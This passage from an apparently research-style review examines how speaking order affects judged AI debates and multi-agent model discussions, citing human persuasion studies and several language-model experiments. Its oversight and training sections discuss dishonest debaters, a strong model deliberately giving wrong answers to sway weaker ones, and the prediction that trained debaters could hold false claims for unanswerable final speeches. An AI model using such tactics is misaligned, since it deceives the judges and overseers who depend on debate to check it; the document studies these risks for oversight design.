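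Most of the remaining cases were easy. The system's balanced accuracy, which gives relevant and irrelevant passages equal weight, was 95.2% in one order and 93.7% in the other. The judges in the detective debates were right only about half the time. A bias can change far more verdicts when judges are close to guessing. In terms of log-odds, a bias strong enough to raise a judge's accuracy from 52% to 63% would raise a judge who is right 95% of the time to only about 97%. Some of the difference between the two studies could therefore come from how hard the questions were, even if the same bias were present in both.

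A designer can therefore learn little about hard questions from a swap test on easy ones. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone, so those are the questions to test.

### Primacy and recency in people

Psychologists studied the order of arguments long before AI debate. They call an advantage for the side heard first a primacy effect, and an advantage for the side heard last a recency effect. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in an experiment that the same material can produce either effect (*Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, 1959).

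Miller and Campbell rearranged the record of a lawsuit over damages so that everything favouring one side came in a single block, followed by everything favouring the other. Participants received the two blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinion either straight after the second block or a week later.

| | Opinion straight away | Opinion a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks back to back | No clear order effect | Primacy |
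| Blocks a week apart | Recency | No clear order effect |

Forgetting explains the recency effect. If a week separates the blocks and participants decide right after the second, that block is fresh in their memory while the first has faded. If the blocks come back to back and participants decide a week later, both have faded about equally, and a smaller advantage for the first block becomes visible.

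A judge who reads an AI debate in one sitting and decides immediately matches the conditions in the top left cell, where order made no clear difference. The strongest recency effect in this experiment depends on a delay that AI debates don't have. There is even less reason to expect this effect from a model judge, which has the entire transcript available when it decides.

Later work found order effects without long delays. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed that these effects depend largely on when people revise their opinion. Someone who updates after each piece of evidence tends to give more weight to the latest evidence (recency). In their model, as a person's belief in a claim gets stronger, evidence against the claim has more effect and evidence for it has less.

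A judge who updates after each speech can favour the last speaker, even when the speeches are equally strong. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% belief in Alice's answer, and each speech moves that belief 40% of the way towards the speaker's side. If Alice speaks first, the belief rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If Bob speaks first, it falls to 30% and then rises to 58%.

People who wait until the end to form an opinion can favour what they read first, particularly when the material is short and simple. They treat the first item as a starting point and adjust too little for the rest. The judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* gave one verdict at the end of a short debate, so a first-speaker advantage would fit this account. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study reported a probability after every round, which should push them towards favouring what they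 read last. Running estimates show when a judge changes sides, but asking for them may also increase the advantage of speaking last.

Which side benefits from the order also seems to depend on motivation. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) found that the first message had more influence when the topic was personally relevant to participants, and the second had more when it wasn't. They suggested that people who think hard about the first message form a firm opinion and then defend it against the second. Careful judges may therefore be no less prone to order effects than careless ones, but may favour the side they read first rather than last.

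Mock trials more often show an advantage for whatever comes late. In *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972), Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli varied which side presented its case first and found that going second helped. In *Finishing Strong* (2005), Costabile and Klein placed the same incriminating evidence earlier or later in a trial. Mock jurors were more likely to convict when it came late, and remembered it better.

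These results apply only partly to debate, because each side in a trial usually speaks in one long block, whereas debaters alternate. Alternating should weaken the recency effect. In the calculation above, if each side gives three speeches and all of Alice's come before Bob's, the judge ends up 81% confident in Bob's answer. If they alternate and Alice goes first, the judge ends up 62% confident in it. The last speaker still benefits, but less, because the opponent spoke only one turn earlier.

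In a real trial, as in a sequential debate, the second side may gain from having heard the first side's case. Experiments with fixed scripts remove this effect and measure only how jurors respond to order.

This research cannot be used to predict reliably which side a human judge of AI debates will favour. The timing in Miller and Campbell's experiment suggests little effect, a single verdict at the end suggests primacy, and running estimates suggest recency. Adding a fixed handicap to one side to correct for position would therefore be a mistake. Assigning half the judges to each reading order works whether they favour the first side or the last, as long as the experimenter also reports the results for each order separately.

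## Language-model debates run in both formats

Only two published studies seem to have run judged debates between language models with both simultaneous and sequential turns. Kenton and colleagues compared judge accuracy and found no significant difference between the formats. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examined who won and found that sequential turns favoured the second debater. The 2026 study of human judges uses simultaneous turns because of this earlier experiment.

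Speaking order can change who wins without changing how often the judge is right, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Both depend heavily on how the researchers set up the debates.

### Judge accuracy on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine existing sets and reduced the answer choices for each question to the correct answer and one wrong answer.

| Kind of task | Sets | Examples | What the debaters have that the judge lacks |
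|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 3 | Questions about stories and encyclopedia articles | The source text, which they can quote |
| Closed | 5 | School mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions | Only the abilities of a stronger model |
| Multimodal | 1 | College-level questions with images | Nothing, because the same model debates and judges |

Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated each question over three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per speech. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all of which are now old models.

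In the main experiments, the debaters took simultaneous turns. Each wrote four candidate speeches, and another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. To compare the two formats, the researchers dropped this selection step, so each debater wrote one speech per round. They found no significant difference in accuracy between them and concluded that Bob's chance to rebut Alice's last speech was unimportant.

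The paper plots the accuracies with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't list them, so the margins here are rough estimates from the number of questions. If accuracy is around 70% and each question gets one debate per format, the margin of error on the difference between formats is about 5 percentage points for the five closed tasks together, 6.5 for the three extractive tasks and 11 for the multimodal task. In most of their experiments the researchers had each question debated twice, which could shrink these margins by up to 30%. The result is therefore good evidence against a large change in accuracy, but the experiments could easily have missed a change of three points.

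### Why an extra reply may not have mattered

Letting Bob answer Alice's latest speech can help the judge only if replies are useful, and they didn't seem to be in these experiments. When Kenton and colleagues cut the debates from three rounds to one, which removed all replies, accuracy didn't change significantly.

More rounds hadn't helped Khan and colleagues' model judges either, and the researchers inferred that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the opening speeches may already settle questions about stories. They also point out that Khan's judges did better with the debaters' quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. If judges decide mainly from the quotations, it matters little who argues last.

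Some judges also failed to use good replies. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates from the closed tasks in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were logic puzzles, in which the judge had to work out something from a list of rules, such as whether a cat called Fae is herbivorous. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing the interpretation that suited its answer.

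The debaters' instructions may have held Bob back as well. The paper prints the same round-by-round instructions for Alice and Bob:

1. In the first round, construct an opening argument.
2. In the second round, list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument and criticise it.
3. In the third round, list the opponent's criticisms of your argument and answer them.

These instructions suit simultaneous turns, where each debater sees the opponent's opening before the second round and the opponent's criticisms before the third. With sequential turns, Bob can already see Alice's opening when he writes his own, but the first instruction doesn't include attacking it. In the third round, Alice can't answer Bob's attacks, but he is instructed to defend himself. The general guidance offered credit for counterarguments, so Bob may have attacked anyway. A prompt instructing him to take advantage of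 speaking last would have been a harder test of whether the asymmetry matters.

### A bias that cancels out of the average

Kenton and colleagues also tested for position bias. Alice always argued for answer 1, so a preference for answer 2 was also a preference for Bob and for the speech read last in each round. For each judge, they averaged the numbers of the answers it picked, 1 or 2. An average of 1.5 means no preference, and 1.6 means the judge picked answer 2 in 60% of debates.

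The judges often had a position bias, which was stronger in debates than in consultancy or when they answered alone. The researchers then ran a second debate on each question with the two answers in the opposite order. Accuracy and the average answer number didn't change significantly, although the results became slightly less variable. They concluded that randomly assigning the correct answer to position 1 or 2 is enough, without a second debate.

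This is probably right for measuring accuracy. A judge who leans towards answer 2 does better when the correct answer is in position 2 and worse when it is in position 1. These effects roughly cancel across many questions, although individual verdicts still depend on which answer came first.

Kenton and colleagues report only accuracy when they compare turn formats. The average answer number could also have shown whether Bob gained from reading Alice's latest speech. If he did, judges would have picked answer 2 more often with sequential turns.

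### Who won the moral debates

Carro and colleagues used questions without an agreed correct answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should exaggerate their certifications to a client, or whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. A few asked for opinions on contested topics, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

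The researchers started with 300 questions and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their own positions. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145. The four models then debated one another in all six pairings. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

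In both formats, each pair of models debated every question twice. In the simultaneous format, the models swapped sides for the second debate, and the judge read each transcript in both orders. In the sequential format, a different model opened each time, and the judge read each transcript once. Each pairing produced 290 sequential debates.

If speaking order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of the 290. Winning 163 or more, about 56%, would be significant at the usual 5% level. Carro and colleagues report that in five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more often than chance would produce. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the second debater's estimated win rate was still above 50%.

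That exception is weak evidence against an order effect because the pairing was very unequal, with o3 winning 76% of its sequential debates against Gemini. Speaking order can change fewer verdicts when the pairing is more one-sided. If one model won every debate, the second debater would win exactly half, because each model spoke second in half of them.

Carro and colleagues interpret the result as the judge's bias towards the second debater. But the second debater had also read the opponent's latest speech, and the sequential debates can't separate that advantage from a position bias. How the debaters got their sides could also explain the result.

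### How the second debater got its side

Before each sequential debate, the researchers asked the first debater which side it preferred to defend. They also gave it a description of the judge, or persona, written to clash with the model's own beliefs. In one example, a model that put duty above retribution had to persuade a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their own position to suit the persona, but rarely did so without one. The second debater had to defend the other side.

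But the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the persona and was instructed to be objective. The first debater had therefore often chosen its side to appeal to a persona the judge didn't have, leaving its opponent the side that matched the first debater's initial belief.

This could hurt the first debater in two ways. In the study, models were less persuasive when they argued against their beliefs. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also have shared many of those beliefs. An objective judge, for instance, seems unlikely to be easily persuaded that a trainer should lie about certifications.

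The judge had firm preferences. Across the 12 sequential debates on each question, it picked its more frequent choice 85.9% of the time on average. A judge tossing a coin would average about 61%, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance. An order effect could produce some of this consistency if the first debater kept choosing the same side and losing. But the figure was almost as high, at 84.5%, in the simultaneous debates, where each model defended both sides and the judge read each side first half the time. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

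They argue that letting each model open once rules out any effect of how they assigned the sides. The table gives a counterexample, with two debates on the same question between Claude and GPT-4o and a judge that always prefers side Y, regardless of speaking order.

| Sides the models choose | Claude opens | GPT-4o opens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | Claude defends X, GPT-4o defends Y | GPT-4o defends X, Claude defends Y | The second debater wins both |
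| Both choose Y | Claude defends Y, GPT-4o defends X | GPT-4o defends Y, Claude defends X | The first debater wins both |
| Claude chooses X, GPT-4o chooses Y | Claude defends X, GPT-4o defends Y | GPT-4o defends Y, Claude defends X | GPT-4o wins both, once from each position |

When the models agree about which side would please the persona, the first debater has that side in both debates. Changing who opens doesn't correct for this. If the persona's side is usually the one the real judge dislikes, most of the questions the models agree on will fall in the top row.

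A modest imbalance in how often the second debater defends the judge's preferred side would be enough to produce a significant result, even if speaking second gave no advantage. Suppose the judge picks its preferred side 85% of the time regardless of order, and the second debater defends that side in 60% of debates. The second debater then wins 0.60 × 85% + 0.40 × 15% = 57% of the time, or about 165 debates out of 290. If it has the preferred side in 70% of debates, it wins 64%.

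This possible explanation is based on the design and may account for only part of the result. The models didn't always switch sides to suit the persona, and the judge won't have shared their beliefs on every question. Carro and colleagues could check by comparing how often the first and second debaters win when arguing the judge's preferred side. If speaking second helps, the second debater should win more often with the same side of the same question.

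The prompts differed too. The first debater's opening instructions forbade a concluding summary because more rounds would follow, and the second debater's didn't. A summary at the end of one 200-word speech probably made little difference. In later rounds, both debaters received the same instructions to find flaws in the opponent's reasoning and answer criticisms. The second debater was therefore explicitly instructed to attack in its final speech, unlike Bob in the debates of Kenton and colleagues. That could be one reason speaking second mattered more here.

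### The ratings in both formats

Carro and colleagues also summarised each model's persuasiveness as an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. The predicted odds of winning depend only on the difference between two models' ratings. If the ratings are equal, each model is expected to win half the time, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model odds of 10 to 1.

| Debater | Sequential rating | Simultaneous rating |
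|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 |

The top two models stay in the same order, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash change places. In the sequential format, Gemini leads GPT-4o by 6 points and should win about 51% of their debates. In the simultaneous format, GPT-4o leads by 53 points and should win about 58%. The sequential gap is too small to mean much, so the clearer finding is GPT-4o's lead in the simultaneous format.

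Turn order may not be the cause, because the formats also differed in how sides were assigned. In the simultaneous debates, both models defended both sides of every question, while in the sequential ones the first debater chose its side to suit the persona. The debates in which GPT-4o argued against its own beliefs greatly lowered its sequential rating. A model that argues poorly for positions it doesn't hold does worse when it chooses those positions than when it has to defend both sides.

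Speaking second could still be an advantage even though the two formats produce similar ratings. Every model opened half of its sequential debates, so any benefit from speaking second largely cancels out when the ratings combine the two positions. A researcher who only wants to rank debaters can therefore use either format and get much the same order, at least when their ratings are as far apart as o3's and the other models'.

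### How both results could be true

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks last and 60% of the time when the honest debater speaks first. If the two orders are equally common, overall accuracy is 70%. Comparing overall accuracy would show no difference between this sequential format and a simultaneous one in which the judge is also right 70% of the time.

| | Judge accuracy | Second speaker's win rate |
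|---|---|---|
| Honest debater speaks second | 80% | 80% |
| Dishonest debater speaks second | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 60% |

The second speaker wins 60% of these debates. An experimenter would need only about 190 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage, but could not detect it from the average accuracy, however many debates they ran.

More generally, let *s* be the judge's accuracy with simultaneous turns. Suppose that reading the opponent's latest speech adds *h* to the chance of winning for an honest second speaker, and *d* for a dishonest one. The judge is then right with probability *s* + *h* when the honest debater speaks second and *s* − *d* when the dishonest debater does. Averaging over the two cases gives:

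- judge accuracy = *s* + (*h* − *d*)/2
- second speaker's win rate = 50% + (*h* + *d*)/2

Accuracy changes only if one kind of debater benefits more than the other, whereas the win rate depends on their combined benefit. In the example, *h* and *d* are both 10 percentage points.

If the judge also favours whatever it reads last, the second speaker's win rate rises by a further amount, *r*. This helps honest and dishonest debaters equally, so it does not change average accuracy in this simple calculation.

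Kenton and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about *h* − *d*. It suggests that reading the opponent's latest speech either helped neither debater much or helped both about equally. With a 5-point margin of error on accuracy, one side could still have gained 10 points more than the other. If lies are easier to refute than to tell, the honest debater should gain more from an extra reply, and sequential turns should raise accuracy. They found no sign of this, though their judges didn't benefit from extra rounds either.

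Carro and colleagues measured the second speaker's win rate, which combines *h*, *d* and *r* with the effect of the sides. Strictly, *h* and *d* don't apply to moral questions without a correct answer. Their study can't show whether sequential turns make a judge more or less accurate, and Kenton's comparison can't show whether those turns help the second speaker.

The cancellation isn't quite exact for a judge who weighs evidence in terms of odds. Suppose the judge would be right 70% of the time if speaking order had no effect, and speaking second multiplies a debater's odds of winning by 1.5. The judge is then right about 78% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 61% when the honest debater speaks first. Overall accuracy falls from 70% to 69.3%, while the second speaker wins 58% of debates. Detecting this drop in accuracy would take about 70,000 debates in each format, while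 detecting the second speaker's advantage would take about 270.

An order effect makes individual verdicts less dependable even when it doesn't lower average accuracy. In the 80/60 example, speaking order decides the verdict on at least a fifth of the questions. Kovařík and Carey's order-reversal test would detect this, but a comparison of average accuracy would not.

Reporting accuracy separately for each speaking order is therefore useful and takes little extra work. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) did this for model judges assessing claims about Covid and climate change. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on speaker order, while Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, was less sensitive to it, especially on climate claims. The direction of the effect may also differ for people, since the human judges of the detective debates in *AI Safety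 via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* did better when the correct side spoke first.

### The comparison neither study made

Neither study separates the advantage of having read the opponent's speech from the advantage of being read last by the judge. Their data could provide a first estimate, since in a simultaneous debate any advantage for the side read last comes from how the judge responds to reading order.

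Suppose the side read last wins 56% of simultaneous debates, and the second speaker wins 60% of sequential ones. Reading order then accounts for 6 points of the second speaker's 10-point advantage over an even split, and the extra information accounts for the other 4. To make this comparison, Kenton and colleagues would only need to count how often their judges picked answer 2 in each format. Carro and colleagues had their judge read the simultaneous debates in both orders, so they could count how often the side read last won. They would also have to correct for how the debaters got their sides.

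This subtraction assumes that a judge's preference for the last speech is equally strong in both formats, which may not be true. A direct rebuttal could gain more from coming last than a speech written without seeing the opponent's, because it leaves the judge with an unanswered objection.

A better experiment would vary information and reading order independently, using a single debate that splits at the end:

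1. Alice and Bob debate for two rounds with simultaneous turns, and Alice then writes her final speech.
2. Bob writes his final speech twice, once without seeing Alice's final speech and once after reading it.
3. Different copies of the judge read each version with Bob's final speech either before or after Alice's.

The four transcripts are identical up to Bob's final speech, so differences in the earlier arguments can't affect the comparison. The experimenter would assign the correct answer to Bob in half the debates and give both debaters the same instructions.

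An informed reply is awkward to place before the speech it answers. One solution is to tell Bob, in both versions, to write a speech that makes sense on its own and never mentions or quotes Alice's final speech. He can still use what he has read to choose which evidence to present and which objection to preempt. Another model could check his speech for references to hers. This restriction would weaken some rebuttals, so the experimenter should also collect an ordinary reply from Bob, shown only after Alice's speech, to measure how much the restriction hurts his performance.

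The table gives invented results for Bob's win rate, to show how to read them.

| | Judge reads Bob before Alice | Judge reads Bob after Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob hasn't seen Alice's final speech | 47% | 53% |
| Bob has seen Alice's final speech | 51% | 61% |

With these numbers, seeing Alice's speech is worth 4 points to Bob when the judge reads his speech first and 8 points when the judge reads it last. Being read last instead of first is worth 6 points if he wrote without seeing hers and 10 if he saw it. Each advantage is larger when Bob also has the other. The simple subtraction would miss this because it would attribute all 8 points between the two cells on the right to information, although the same information is worth only 4 points when Bob is read first.

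Splitting each cell by whether Bob is honest would give separate estimates of *h* and *d*. If honest Bobs gain more from seeing Alice's speech than dishonest Bobs do, sequential turns should make the judge more accurate, and a designer could correct for the reading order in some other way. If dishonest Bobs gain more, the designer has a reason to keep the final speeches simultaneous.

In an ordinary sequential debate, Alice also knows that Bob will read her final speech before he writes his, so she might hedge, answer his likely objections in advance, or hold back a weak claim. To isolate the effect of what Bob learns, the experimenter should give Alice the same instructions in all four versions. In a second set of debates, the experimenter could tell her that Bob will reply, to measure how much of the first speaker's disadvantage she can avoid by preparing.

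The choice of questions also matters. Elasky and Nakasako describe debates in which newer models argued about their own solutions. Both GPT-5 solutions were correct 82% of the time on programming problems, compared with 44% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. When both solutions are correct, neither debater has a wrong answer to expose. Assigning the debaters opposite answers avoids this problem. Reading replies also needs to improve judges' performance on the chosen questions, since the comparison would otherwise repeat the weakness of the Kenton experiment.

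Cost shouldn't prevent anyone from running this with model judges. Detecting a 6-point difference in Bob's win rate would take about 1,100 debates per cell if the cells were independent, and probably fewer here because the transcripts share their earlier rounds. By comparison, Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls for their study.

The same design could test whether the advantage grows as debaters get better at winning. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* proposes a low-compute substitute for training, in which a debater generates several speeches and submits the one that scores best. The researchers report accuracy gains of 20–40% from choosing among ten candidates, and they can apply the selection to each player separately. An experimenter could therefore strengthen only Bob's final speech and see whether this helps him more when he has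 read Alice's.

The model that scores Bob's blind speeches and selects one would need the same restrictions as Bob. If it could see Alice's final speech, it would pick the candidate that happens to answer her best. Bob would then benefit from information he was not supposed to have, and the simultaneous debate would become partly sequential.

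## Group discussions among models without an outside judge

Researchers also use the word "debate" for an arrangement with no judge and no assigned sides, which they usually call multi-agent debate. Several models work on the same problem. Each gives an answer, reads the others' responses, and may revise its answer. After a set number of rounds, the group's answer is usually the one most of the models give.

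Speaking order works differently in group discussions because the models' own votes decide the outcome. A model can win by persuading the others, whereas a debater who must defend a fixed answer can win only by persuading the judge.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the standard simultaneous version, in which all the models first answer independently. In each later round, every model reads the others' answers from the previous round and answers again. With sequential turns, only the first answer is independent.

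Simultaneous and sequential turns are both common. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and classified 42% of the designs as sequential, 47% as simultaneous and 8% as a mixture. They found that researchers who use sequential turns rarely control for the order of speakers.

### One strong model and two weak ones

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) controlled the speaking order. Each group had two copies of a weak model and one stronger model. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, with the strong model either first or last, and the majority answer in the last round counted as the group's. The researchers tested ten pairings of weak and strong models on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

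They also recorded what each model answered on its own. They then took the cases where the strong and weak models had disagreed and the group ended with one of their two answers. The strong model's influence is the share of these cases in which the group ended with the strong model's answer.

| Benchmark | Influence, strong model first | Influence, strong model last | Group accuracy, strong model first | Group accuracy, strong model last |
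|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many subjects) | 81% | 45% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75% | 54% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning in many subjects) | 82% | 63% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 81% | 73% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 80% | 59% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Speaking first raised the strong model's influence by 21 percentage points on average, with an increase for every pairing on every benchmark. Group accuracy was 2.3 points higher when the strong model spoke first. This gain was less consistent, appearing in 30 of the 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark, but it was statistically significant overall.

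Accuracy changed much less than influence for two reasons. First, only about 45% of questions counted toward the influence measure, so a 21-point shift changes the winning side on about 9% of all questions. Second, replacing the weak models' answer with the strong model's doesn't always improve accuracy, because in some cases the weak models were right or all the models were wrong.

In both orders, the group did better than the strong model alone, which scored 62.3% (the weak models averaged 41.3%). Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the strong model answered only once when alone but had four chances to reconsider in the group.

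Speaking order affected influence less when the strong model was much better than the weak ones. The strong model's lead in solo accuracy averaged 21 points, and each additional point reduced the influence it lost from speaking last by about 0.4 points. By that estimate, a strong model with a 31-point lead would lose about 17 points of influence, and one with an 11-point lead about 25. Xu and colleagues found no such pattern for accuracy. This may be because a strong model with a small lead defers more often, but to answers nearly as good as its own.

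### Speaking first or facing a majority

One question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the metal piece that locks a wheel to a shaft. When working by itself, the strong model correctly answered that it was the diameter of the shaft. In the group, both weak models spoke first and chose the thickness of the key. The strong model then gave their answer without mentioning its own, and all three kept it until the end.

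The effect that Xu and colleagues call first-speaker bias could be partly deference to the majority. They kept the two weak copies next to each other on purpose, so the strong model either opened the discussion or, as in the example, spoke after the other two members had already agreed on an answer. Putting the strong model between the weak copies would help to separate the two explanations. Speaking second should be nearly as bad as speaking third if the effect comes from who opens the discussion, but much better if it comes from deference to the majority.

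*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) gives further evidence that models conform. Groups of models worked on logic puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or can do either, discussing one character at a time. A model that started in a correct majority was still right afterwards more than 97% of the time, but one that started in a wrong majority corrected itself in 3.6% to 34.4% of cases, depending on the model. Weaker models corrected themselves least often.

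This doesn't measure conformity cleanly, since a model in a wrong majority had also reached the wrong answer by itself and might have kept it without any company. (The study also reports that "debate order" made little difference, but this refers to the order in which the models discussed the characters, not to who spoke first.)

### Making the strong model harder to sway

Xu and colleagues tried to fix the strong-last order with prompts based on agreeableness, a personality trait that describes how readily someone accommodates others. The low-agreeableness prompt told a model to challenge flaws in other models' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence.

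| Instructions, with the strong model speaking last | Strong model's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong model less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong model less agreeable, weak models more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Strong model more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |

Making the strong model less agreeable recovered a little under half of the influence and about 70% of the accuracy lost when it spoke last. In the question about keys, it kept its answer, which both weak models adopted in the second round.

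Also making the weak models more accommodating gave the strong model even more influence, but the group became slightly less accurate. Xu and colleagues think this suggests that the weak models contribute something useful when they don't simply defer. Prompts about extraversion changed how much the models wrote but had no consistent effect on which model prevailed.

The benefit may depend on the prompt's wording. The researchers also gave one pair of models a shorter prompt that named the trait without describing any behaviour. The group with the less agreeable strong model scored 74.2%, the best of the eight personality conditions, but the same pair averaged 74.4% across the four benchmarks with no personality prompt. The shorter prompt slightly increased the strong model's influence without making the group more accurate.

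A simpler remedy is to let the strong model speak first, which gave 68.8% without any special instructions. A short test on sample questions could establish which model is stronger. Xu and colleagues compared only two sequential orders, so their results don't show whether simultaneous turns would have done better than either.

### Simultaneous and sequential groups compared

An early comparison of the two formats comes from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*. They used a panel of models to decide which of two chatbot answers was better, and counted a decision as accurate if it matched the majority of three human raters. Their "one-by-one" strategy is sequential and their "simultaneous-talk" strategy is meant to cancel the effect of speaking order. With three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds, the results were:

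| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ChatGPT model alone | 53.8% |
| One-by-one | 60% |
| Simultaneous talk | 55% |
| Simultaneous talk, with another model summarising each round | 55% |

The sequential panel's lead amounts to only four of the 80 questions. Even if the two panels disagreed on just those four, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. The formats also allowed different amounts of discussion. With three models and two rounds, a sequential discussion can contain a chain of six messages in which each responds to the one before, while a simultaneous one allows a chain of two. The experiment is of historical interest mainly because later researchers adopted its names for the formats. It provides little evidence about which format is more accurate, particularly for current models.

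*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) made a more controlled comparison. Over two rounds, three models, two of them very small, estimated how world events such as a wildfire in a Canadian oil region would affect US inflation. The experiment covered 20 events, with five runs each. In one format, each model saw only what others had already said in the current round. In another, it saw only the previous round. In a third, the models answered without seeing one another's responses.

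| Measure | Current round visible | Previous round visible | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of turns that name another model and use a word such as "agree" or "challenge" | 32.0% | 28.2% | Not applicable |
| Difference in vocabulary between responses (0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Fall in disagreement between the forecasts (0 to 1) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

None of the differences between the first two formats was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The design may also explain the slightly higher rate of references in the first format. When the current round is visible, four of the six turns have an earlier speech to refer to, compared with three of six when only the previous round is visible. Counting only those turns, the first format has the lower rate, at about 48% compared with 56%.

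The last measure also needs careful interpretation. Models with no contact scored 0.33, although they couldn't have influenced one another. The measure counts any increase in disagreement as zero, so random movement in the forecasts gives a positive average.

A fourth format did produce significantly more agreement, at 0.65. After the first round, a separate model scored the speakers, gave the better ones a higher chance of speaking early and silenced the worst. But a silenced model can't disagree, which could explain part of the increase.

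The study didn't measure whether the forecasts were accurate, and groups can agree on a wrong answer. It also covers only one task, and its first format isn't quite sequential debate as defined earlier, because the models can no longer see the previous round. The study shuffled the speaking order, so the results don't show whether the first speaker had an advantage.

Order can still affect a group discussion when models take simultaneous turns. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, used simultaneous turns and varied only the order in which each model read the others' answers. Answers listed later carried more weight. Listing the correct answers last raised one small model's accuracy by 22.8 points on a set of logic problems. Nobody can use that ordering in practice, since it requires knowing the correct answers.

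Participants can favour whatever they read last, a reading-order effect like the position bias of some model judges. In the groups studied by Xu and colleagues, the first speaker gained an advantage despite any such tendency.

### Why the first speaker gains in a vote

Suppose one strong model starts with answer X and two weak models start with Y. Each speaks once, and then they vote. If the strong model speaks first and each weak model independently adopts X half the time, X wins unless both keep Y, so it wins 75% of the time. If the strong model speaks last, both weak models have already settled on Y, so Y wins. More rounds narrow the gap between the two speaking orders by giving a strong model that speaks last another chance to persuade the weak ones.

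Having the last word is worth little in a group vote because it can change only the speaker's own vote. In a judged debate, the judge who decides the result hears the last word. The debaters' answers are also usually fixed, so the first speaker can't win the opponent over, while the second can tailor a reply. The second-speaker advantage that Carro and colleagues reported with a model judge is therefore compatible with a first-speaker advantage in a voting group.

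Speaking first can also be a disadvantage without a judge. In *CalBench* (2026), models negotiated meeting times while trying to keep their calendars private. The first speaker often shaped the negotiation by proposing or ruling out times, but first speakers revealed more private information than later ones. Their excess-disclosure scores averaged 4.71, compared with 3.78 for later speakers.

### What carries over to oversight

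The direction of the effect doesn't apply to a debate between two models with assigned answers. But the tendency to adopt earlier answers matters wherever an oversight system lets models agree. If model judges take turns discussing a debate, they could end up repeating the first judge's opinion. Recording every judge's verdict before the discussion would preserve their independent views and show how many judges changed their minds. The same tendency could affect a critic that is allowed to endorse the proposed solution it reads, as in the design of Elasky and colleagues, unless training rewards the critic enough for finding errors.

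The advice to let the strongest model speak first applies least well to oversight. It worked for Xu and colleagues because all three models were trying to answer correctly and the strong one was right more often. In oversight, the strong model is the one whose honesty is in doubt. If it deliberately gave a wrong answer, speaking first would help that answer spread to the weaker models, and an instruction to resist correction would make it harder for them to object.

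## Turn order in training and in formats with fixed roles

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have simply prompted ordinary language models to debate. Training rewards whatever wins the judge's verdict, so trained debaters may find ways to exploit turn order that prompted ones never try. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debate, but the two formats could still differ after training.

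### Tactics that training could reward

The tactics below are predictions, and no published study seems to have tested them.

Debaters might learn through training to save their best claim for a speech that nobody can answer. Suppose a false claim wins the debate 70% of the time if the opponent can't reply to it and 40% if the opponent can. A debater that has only been prompted might make the claim as soon as it comes up, but training would reward holding it until the last speech. An honest debater has less reason to wait, because a true claim that survives any reply is equally persuasive early or late.

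Simultaneous turns leave both final speeches unanswered, so training in that format could reward this tactic on both sides of every debate.

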